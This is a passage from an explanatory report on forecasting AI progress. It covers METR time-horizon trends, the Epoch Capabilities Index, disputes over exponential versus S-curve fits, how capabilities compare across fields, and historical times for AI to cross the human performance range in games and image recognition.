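METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line, so horizons have grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The slope depends on the period measured, however. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, gives the doubling times below. The last column uses each one to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, to the 1,000 hours used earlier as a guess for an open maths problem.

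| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | September 2027 |

### From contest problems to research problems

The human times for contest maths are partly guesswork. For a practice version of the AIME, METR split the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. That gives about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. METR then adjusted for failure by using the expected time until somebody succeeds. It assumed that a strong contestant gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the estimate for the last question rises from 24 minutes to about four hours, which is longer than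 the exam.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how long questions in the MATH benchmark take people by timing himself on 28 of them, 24 of which he got right. Based on estimates like this, AI's time horizons in 2025 were similar for contest maths and software.

Research problems are much harder to place on the scale. METR's human times come from people who completed the task, and nobody has solved an open problem. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes that a mathematician may work on one problem on and off for decades, and so considers human time a critical measure of difficulty. But forecasters could count work done "on and off" very differently. If one counts a problem as six months of work and another counts it as 30 years, their estimates differ by a factor of 60, or about six doublings. That is nearly a year and a half of AI progress at 89 days per doubling, or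 more than three years at 196 days.

METR also counts only work that people can't easily divide. By its definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a long search that many people could share also counts as many shorter tasks. Many of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked in parallel, so the amount of text they wrote can't be converted into a task length.

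A single success is also much weaker evidence than a 50% success rate. Tao thought an AI tool had perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of solving any given Erdős problem. With a slope of 0.6, a 2% chance corresponds to a task about 90 times as long as the horizon. An AI with a horizon of only 11 hours would solve about 2% of problems that take people 1,000 hours.

This affects the two-month doubling time that the tunnel-auditing example took from maths. That calculation started with school word problems, which models solved about 92% of the time, and ended with an open problem that one model solved once. If the slope of 0.6 applies throughout, a 92% success rate on three-minute problems implies a horizon of about 50 minutes in 2023. If the later model had a 2% chance of solving a 1,000-hour problem, its horizon was about 11 hours. That makes fewer than four doublings instead of 14, and a doubling time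 of nearly eight months instead of two. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real success rate, but the estimated doubling time depends heavily on it.

METR's own tasks don't cover horizons this long. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the long tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. The tests therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the usual guidance from a manager.

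### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. METR's formula has the same shape, but METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, while Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

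Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K but 1% on a practice AIME, so the AIME must be much harder. GPT-5 got 87% on the same AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder again. These links let the index compare GPT-5 with the largest Llama 2 model from 2023, which scored 70% on GSM8K but has no scores on the other two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once.

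Epoch AI sets the size of a point by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released about 14 months apart. Near the middle of a benchmark's score range, one point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and about 5 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

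Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found a close exponential fit. On their figures, the horizon doubles with roughly every four or five ECI points. The same progress can therefore be linear on the ECI and exponential in time horizons, so whether AI progress "is exponential" depends on the scale used to measure it.

The index reduces a model to one number, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images. They also think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them.

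A more serious limitation for maths is that the ECI uses only benchmark scores, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect it. METR's scale has a similar gap because its longest tasks take around a day of work. A curve on either scale therefore covers the progress that led up to AI's famous results in maths, but not the results themselves.

### Separate scores for maths and software

Epoch AI also publishes an ECI for maths and another for software engineering, but because of how they are calculated, comparing the two curves can't show which field improved faster. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as in the general index.

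Suppose that between those two models, AI had improved by 40 units in maths and 10 in software on some common scale. After rescaling, both curves would rise by 20 points. Epoch AI built the separate scores to rise at the pace of the general index, and it warns readers in its documentation not to use them to compare long-term trends.

Subject-specific ECI scores are useful for comparing models. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is better at maths than its overall level would suggest. The scores can also show a sudden jump in one field, or a company's models moving from below to above average in that field. But to compare rates of improvement, a forecaster needs a unit from outside the scores, such as human time.

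### How firm the trend is

METR's estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a blog post by shash42, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on anyway. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon a good deal by improving the model at a few kinds of task.

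The same post suggests that the exponential trend is little more than a product of the logistic formula. A METR employee replied in the comments that other formulas give the same trend, because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. This answers the objection about the formula well, but it also shows how much the trend depends on measuring task length in human time. Another commenter noted that Opus 4.5 had about three times the horizon of OpenAI's o3, based on raw scores of 75% and 66%.

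In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty without that assumption, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

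Their version predicted results on tasks held out of the fit better than the standard method did on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in the same way for longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a year, AI would reach research-length problems sooner than the trend predicts. It would reach them later if difficulty rises steeply over that range.

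The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a projected date by a little more than one doubling time. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

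Over the range METR has tested, the slope is much better established than any single horizon. Nobody has measured whether the slope holds from hours to years, so a forecaster who projects it that far is assuming that it does.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

An S-curve looks like an exponential at first, then levels off. METR considered and rejected this shape because it saw no sign of a slowdown. Without a visible slowdown, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

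Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found that its inflection point had passed on 6 June 2025. They argued that better base models drove progress until about the end of 2024, when training models to reason at length took over. Their fuller model gives each contribution its own S-curve and multiplies the two. The reasoning curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

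The simple S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the error in the horizon itself, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, the few models with the longest horizons largely determine the error, whereas with it, a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair. They also tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and they describe the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

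Later scores don't fit the simple S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the bend. METR estimated that the best models around June 2025 had time horizons of between an hour and a half and two hours, so a bend then would imply a ceiling of three or four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

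The exponential trend also underestimated progress. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January, Cotra had guessed 24 hours, but by early March that already seemed much too low.

The fuller model is harder to test because it diverges from METR's trend only in July 2026. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published results from a new round of tests on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. AI also solved both of its Millennium problems after the forecasts diverge. The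 plateau has not appeared so far, though four or five months is a short test.

In the same update, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The continuing exponential therefore describes progress on tasks with a clear standard of success. It doesn't show whether ability at other work follows an S-curve, an exponential or neither.

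Ge and colleagues could defend their model by replying that a new breakthrough arrived in time, since their forecast allowed for one. But that would make the model much less useful for prediction, because nobody can predict when breakthroughs will happen. Extrapolating METR's trend has a similar weakness, because it assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as fast as they have since 2019, without explaining where they will come from.

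A forecast can also go wrong if growth slows without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 1,000 hours in early 2028 with tenfold annual growth, or in early 2030 with threefold growth.

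Growth could also speed up. Kwa considers it a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential, because an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. There is little data on how much faster. Kwa notes that in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures, changing only the assumed speedup can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

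## Whether other fields improve at the same rate

The doubling times so far come almost entirely from software and contest maths. A same-rate projection depends on AI improving at a similar pace in the target field, and few researchers have checked whether it does. METR made the broadest comparison in July 2025, when it estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks covering contest maths, science questions, software, computer use, video and self-driving. That comparison covers only models released before AI won Olympiad gold, and only some of the fields have newer measurements.

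### METR's nine benchmarks

METR relied mainly on scores that others had published. It chose benchmarks with results for many leading models and at least a rough idea of how long the tasks take people. Its usual method requires knowing which tasks each model solved, but most leaderboards give only an overall percentage. In those cases, METR used the slope of 0.6 from its own software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

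Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 8-minute horizon would score 50%, and a model with a 32-minute horizon would score 73%. Working backwards from the score to the horizon is reasonably reliable in the middle of the range but quite unreliable near the top. A score of 95% implies a horizon of more than six hours if the slope is 0.6, but only about an hour and a half if it is 1.2. METR saw this problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest questions with a slope much steeper than 0.6, where this method greatly exaggerated the horizon of one high-scoring model. METR also estimated the slope where separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions were available.

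Contest maths, PhD-level science questions and software had similar horizons, roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. The horizon on the practice AIME doubled about every three months, towards the fast end of that range. In computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put the field about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

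METR had to use a different method for self-driving. It took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over, and converted it to driving time. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving for about 0.69k minutes without one. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't get the data to include it. The slowest rate in the study therefore covers only Tesla, and the field as a whole may have improved faster.

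METR acknowledged that its sample of benchmarks covers little of the economy. The benchmarks hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR had too little data on fields with short horizons to tell whether fields that start far behind catch up or stagnate.

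It also predicts that benchmarks will be easier than real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are easy to train on. It leaves open whether real work lags by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate. A constant factor would delay every forecast date by the same amount, while a slower rate would delay later dates more.

### Turning a gap into years

If a field's horizon is 50 times shorter than the horizon in maths, it must double about 5.6 times (log2(50)) to reach the present maths horizon. This takes about 5.6 times the field's own doubling time.

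| Gap | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 11.1 years |

An error in the gap changes the forecast only a little. If the gap is 100 times instead of 50, the field needs one more doubling. An error in the doubling time changes the forecast in proportion, so a forecaster who has time to measure only one should measure the doubling time.

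By the time the other field reaches maths's current level, maths will have improved further. If both double every four months, the second field stays 23 months behind, and a fixed-lag projection works. If the second field doubles every 20 months instead, the ratio between the two levels grows about fivefold each year. The second field would need more than 14 years to reach the level maths will reach in one year.

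The table treats every doubling as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is untrue for software, where difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A field with a 2-minute horizon that is 50 times behind has to reach 100 minutes, and nearly four of the 5.6 doublings it needs would fall in that range. If difficulty rises as slowly there as it does in software, the field might catch up much sooner than the table shows. But nobody knows whether other fields have an easy stretch, or whether it is at the same task lengths.

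### Newer measurements

OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark in METR's study, is now nearly saturated. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the original tasks, which typically take people about two minutes. Assuming METR's usual slope, that score implies a horizon of very roughly 13 minutes. The leading software horizon was already about 12 hours in February 2026, so the gap was at least 55-fold, compared with about 50-fold in March 2025. If this estimate is roughly right, the computer-use horizon has grown about as fast as the software horizon, or a little slower.

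The new tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the AI must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails change what it should do. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, and scored 54.8% when graders gave credit for partial work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes.

But length explains only part of the difficulty. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 11% were easy for the AIs and 44% were hard, though there were few such tasks. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but a model that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software apply only partly to computer use.

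The obstacles have also changed. METR noted that inaccurate mouse clicks featured in more than 75% of the failures sampled by OSWorld's developers. On the new tasks, the models mostly lose track of instructions, miss messages that arrive midway and don't check their work. Past growth in computer use came partly from more accurate clicking, and a forecaster who extrapolates it has to assume that these other problems will be solved as quickly. Claude Fable 5.1's score on a later release of the benchmark suggests that they may be. A Steel.dev leaderboard lists it at 41.7%, twice the earlier record, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

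Cybersecurity has the best new data. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how long a task models can complete 80% of the time when finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so it could no longer measure this length precisely for them.

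A second group, Lyptus Research, got similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the group's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI puts the comparable figure for METR's software tasks at 4.2 months. So cybersecurity has kept pace with software, but since much of it consists of reading and writing code, this is weak evidence about more distant fields. AISI's revision of its own estimate is more informative. Within three months, AISI changed the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which shortens the wait for a field 50 times behind from 3.8 years to 2.2.

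A June 2026 blog post on self-driving, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, uses the same public tracker of Tesla drives as METR and estimates that the distance between critical disengagements doubles about once a year. Tesla's cars were averaging 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, and the post estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when its cars averaged about 48,000, which is about 25 times as far, or 4.6 doublings. Tesla would reach that level around the start of 2031 at one doubling a year, or in early 2034 at METR's estimate of one every 20 months.

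Both dates are uncertain. The new trend is based on six data points, with the latest weighted most heavily, and by 2032 its 90% interval spans about a factor of 100. One version of the software briefly appeared to go 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, because only a few early users had driven with it. METR didn't restrict its count to critical disengagements, so the two doubling times aren't strictly comparable. Both are still much longer than the few months typical of maths and software.

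Some of the variation between fields depends on which company built the model. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been better at software and worse at maths than their general scores predicted. By Claude Opus 4.6, the shortfall in maths was within one point. A forecaster who compared only Claude models would have overestimated how far maths lagged behind software at the frontier.

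### Human levels on one scale

Predicting when AI will pass human experts requires knowing the experts' level as well as AI's rate of improvement. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place experts on a scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which normally includes only models and benchmarks. It used human scores from published studies and treated groups of people as models.

On this scale the average person is at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54, a committee of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The Lab extended the trend of the leading models in a straight line and forecast that AI would reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

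That interval is less than a year wide, but the human level it refers to is based on very little data. The Lab lists two scores for top performers in its main analysis. One is the best player's score on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The other is the 90% that a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got on MATH problems in 2021. Most other groups have two to four scores.

The Lab also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, which tested common sense and puzzle-solving, because the average person ranked above the experts when they were included. The index counted common-sense tests as difficult because they used to be hard for AI. Ordinary people had mostly taken these tests and scored high, while skilled generalists had mostly taken science exams and scored low. With the 8 benchmarks removed, the Lab's date applies only to technical and scientific questions.

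### Four skills instead of one

The researchers followed this with a version that has four skills, finished at the end of August 2026. Each model or group of people has four abilities, s1 to s4, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability, a1 to a4. Apart from an allowance for lucky guesses, the expected score is:

σ(a1s1 + a2s2 + a3s3 + a4s4 − D)

where D is the benchmark's difficulty. A science exam puts most of its weight on one skill and a visual puzzle on another, so experts can beat ordinary people at the first without having to be much better at the second. The new version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a single scale did.

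But there was too little data to determine four skills for every test-taker. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the calculation settled on two different sets of skills, so the researchers had to add two assumptions, called priors. The first requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. The second only favors estimates in which each new model in a family is better than the last, especially after a long gap.

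With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four skills but split six to four on where people stand.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Forecast in six runs | Forecast in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA, FrontierMath | AI has passed every human level | The same |
| Long tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | AI reaches skilled generalists in about August 2026 and passes expert committees by mid-2027 | AI passes every human level very soon |
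| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | AI reaches experts by spring 2027 and passes top performers by mid-2028 | AI is still below the average person |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | None, since nobody has run them on recent models | None |

The two solutions fit the scores equally well, so the six-to-four split isn't a good reason to believe the first. More human scores on long tasks would help most, because forecasts for that skill differ widely and depend on only a few human measurements.

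The result for science questions also means less than it seems to, because the benchmarks reward broad recall. Every model since 2023 scores above every human group on this skill, including models that could not have done a scientist's job. People with doctorates in other subjects got 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

A simplified example shows why the number of skills changes the forecast. Suppose human experts score 4 in both science and puzzles, and AI starts at 0 in both. Each year AI gains 2 points in science and half a point in puzzles. An index that averages the two rises by 1.25 points a year and reaches the human level after 3.2 years. But AI reaches that level after 2 years in science and 8 years in puzzles. The index's date is wrong for both, and adding more science benchmarks to the index would make that date earlier without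 any change in the AI.

The first version counted an Olympiad gold medallist as a top performer, but the second counted one as an expert, so the dates of October 2027 and mid-2028 refer to different people as well as different skills.

FrontierMath draws on the same skill as the science exams. This agrees with METR's finding that AI performance on contest maths and science questions improved together, and suggests that AI's progress in maths is a fair guide to its progress on other hard questions with known answers. It is much weaker evidence about long tasks and puzzles, which required different skills.

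A surprising result on ARC-AGI-3 soon tested the puzzle forecast. In this set of small games without instructions, players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores below 0.5% for both models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving its reasoning. With that system and at its highest effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

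Those players were ordinary members of the public, so the result doesn't show that AI has passed experts at puzzles ahead of schedule. But it does show that trend lines sometimes give little warning, since a forecaster who looked at ARC-AGI-3 scores in the spring would have seen almost nothing to extrapolate.

### Failures on easy tasks

A model can score near the top of one benchmark and still make mistakes that few people would expect. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested it and 17 other models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when the model had to answer all four correctly four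 times each, it passed only 83.4% of the groups.

A model passes a group only if it gets 16 answers right in a row, so even a small error rate can cause many failures. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and passed 92.4% of groups. It would have passed only about 70% if its mistakes had been random, but they were concentrated on a few questions.

These figures don't show that AI is less reliable than people on easy tasks. The people who tried the original questions got 91% right, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to repeat the test. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rates don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

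More important for forecasting, people and the models found different kinds of questions hard. People did worst on questions about maths and following procedures, at 76%, and best on those about images, at 84%. The models did best in maths, at 98%, and worst on images, at 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64. The way the questions were chosen may exaggerate this pattern, since a maths question has to be unusually tricky for a model to get it wrong, and people would find it tricky too. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to match levels across fields by how hard people find them.

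Extra reasoning also helped far more in maths than in vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of groups it passed rose from 55% to 98% in maths and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on images. Longer reasoning produced much of AI's jump on the AIME in 2024, but a forecaster shouldn't expect longer reasoning to produce a similar jump in work that depends on seeing accurately. Newer models can still improve quickly at such work by other means. The share of image groups passed rose from 31% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% with Claude Fable 5.2.

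## How long AI took to pass the human range in games and image recognition

Maths provides forecasters with only one crossing time, of between three and six years. AI has also overtaken the best people at several games and at labelling photographs, and most of those crossings took decades. The main source of dates is a series of short histories by the research group AI Impacts, including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The researchers measured from when a program first did as well as a human beginner to when a program did better than the best human. Where the records were poor, they used looser criteria.

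| Activity | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994, about level with the best player | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below expert level | 2016, expert level | 20 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional level | About 21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015, better than one trained person | 3 |

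Chess has the best scale because players have an Elo rating, calculated from their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score between them. If the gap is d points, the stronger player should take 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, which is 76% for a gap of 200 and 95% for a gap of 500. AI Impacts puts a beginner at 800, the estimated strength of a program from 1957, though it could not trace the source of that estimate. Programs passed the top of the human range in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, above the human record of 2851.

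Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AI Impacts doesn't count that match as the end of AI's crossing of the human range in chess, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. Using the match as the end date would shorten the crossing to 40 years. Mathematicians have no equivalent of chess ratings, so the dates for maths are based on famous wins like Deep Blue's. By the standard AI Impacts applied to chess, AI may not have finished crossing the human range in maths.

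The other dates are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) shows only that programs had passed beginners by 1987. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses as its end point a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. For StarCraft, a video game of military strategy, the start date in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) comes from private conversations with people who write programs to play it.

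ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and a program gets five guesses at the category of each. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner's level at a 19% error rate, the median for five people, who were the researchers and some of their friends. The top level is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had studied the categories. AI's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015.

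The example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, covers only the last part of the human range. Johnson (2018) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that the first program caught 88% of cases, compared with 82% for the average specialist, but correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with the specialist's 95%. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, but gives dates that are 20 years apart.

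### Grace's argument for a slow crossing

These histories grew out of a disagreement about how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. If so, AI should go from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which AI reaches the ordinary level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

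Katja Grace, who wrote several of the AI Impacts histories, instead concluded in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that general AI would take some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. Chess programs had taken about four decades to get from beginner to champion and backgammon programs about two, and Go, translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. Grace argued that an AI combining many slowly improving skills would itself improve slowly, and saw no clear reason why a more general method should be faster.

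Yudkowsky's side can reply that human brains are nearly identical, so a small design change must be enough to turn an ordinary mind into a brilliant one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that harmful mutations would produce large differences between people even if brains are hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it work worse, however hard the machine was to design.

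Grace allowed for faster crossings on easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple perception. ImageNet fits that exception, so its three-year crossing is only weak evidence against the argument. Maths is a much better counterexample, because people study it for decades and the best are far better than beginners. But even the shortest estimate for maths is over three years, which is much slower than reaching Einstein's level overnight.

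Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled, while a very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggests about 300 points per doubling. Crossing a range of 2,000 points would take at least 33 doublings at the first rate and about seven at the second.

### The crossings as a reference class

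A forecaster can treat these crossings as a reference class, which means a set of past cases that the next one is assumed to resemble. Eye disease should be left out because it started near expert level. With five years for maths, the remaining durations are 3, 5, 21, 30, 38 and 49 years. These six numbers mark off seven intervals, including "under 3" and "over 49". If the next field is a random draw from the same pool, it has the same chance of landing in each:

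- a 1 in 7 chance of taking less than 3 years
- a 2 in 7 chance of taking less than 5 years
- a 4 in 7 chance of taking more than 21 years

The median duration is about 25 years. In tunnel auditing, the invented field from earlier, AI reached the trainee's level in August 2024. The reference class puts the most likely middle of the range between 2045 and 2054, but the three direct projections from maths gave 2027, 2027 and 2028. The shortest and longest durations give 2027 and 2073, with a 2 in 7 chance that the true date falls outside those limits.

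The result also depends on which cases the forecaster includes. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, AI took 18 years to go from above-average play to an unbeatable program in limit poker, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes. Adding poker and backgammon lowers the median to about 20 years.

The selection of these cases biases the measured times in both directions. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that people stage contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance. The record therefore rarely includes tasks that computers mastered almost at once, such as spreadsheet calculations. Grace (2013) warned in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about. Games are very easy to score, so AI might take longer to pass the human range in work that is harder to measure.

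### Why the durations differ

The later AI reached beginner level in a field, the faster it usually passed the human range. Draughts and chess programs reached beginner level in the 1950s and took about four and five decades respectively, while ImageNet programs reached it in 2012 and took three years. Some of this pattern is an artefact of the list, which includes only fields where AI has passed the human range. A field where AI reached beginner level in 2012 can appear only if the crossing took 14 years or less. Robotic dexterity was not on the list, however long it had already taken, because AI was still below human level except on specific tasks, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

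These times also depend on when the count starts. The first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, but people had worked on image classification for over 14 years before a program matched an untrained person. Measured from the first known attempt, ImageNet took at least 17 years, StarCraft about 21, draughts 43, and chess and Go 49 each. The longest of these times is about three times the shortest, compared with 16 times for the crossing alone. A quick crossing of the human range may therefore follow many years of work that produced nothing as good as a beginner.

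Hardware explains some of the remaining difference. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year and that each tenfold increase came with a gain of 242 Elo points. For Go the gain was almost the same, 246 points, but computing power doubled every year from 1990. If it had doubled every year for chess, programs would have taken roughly 30 years to cross the human range instead of 49.

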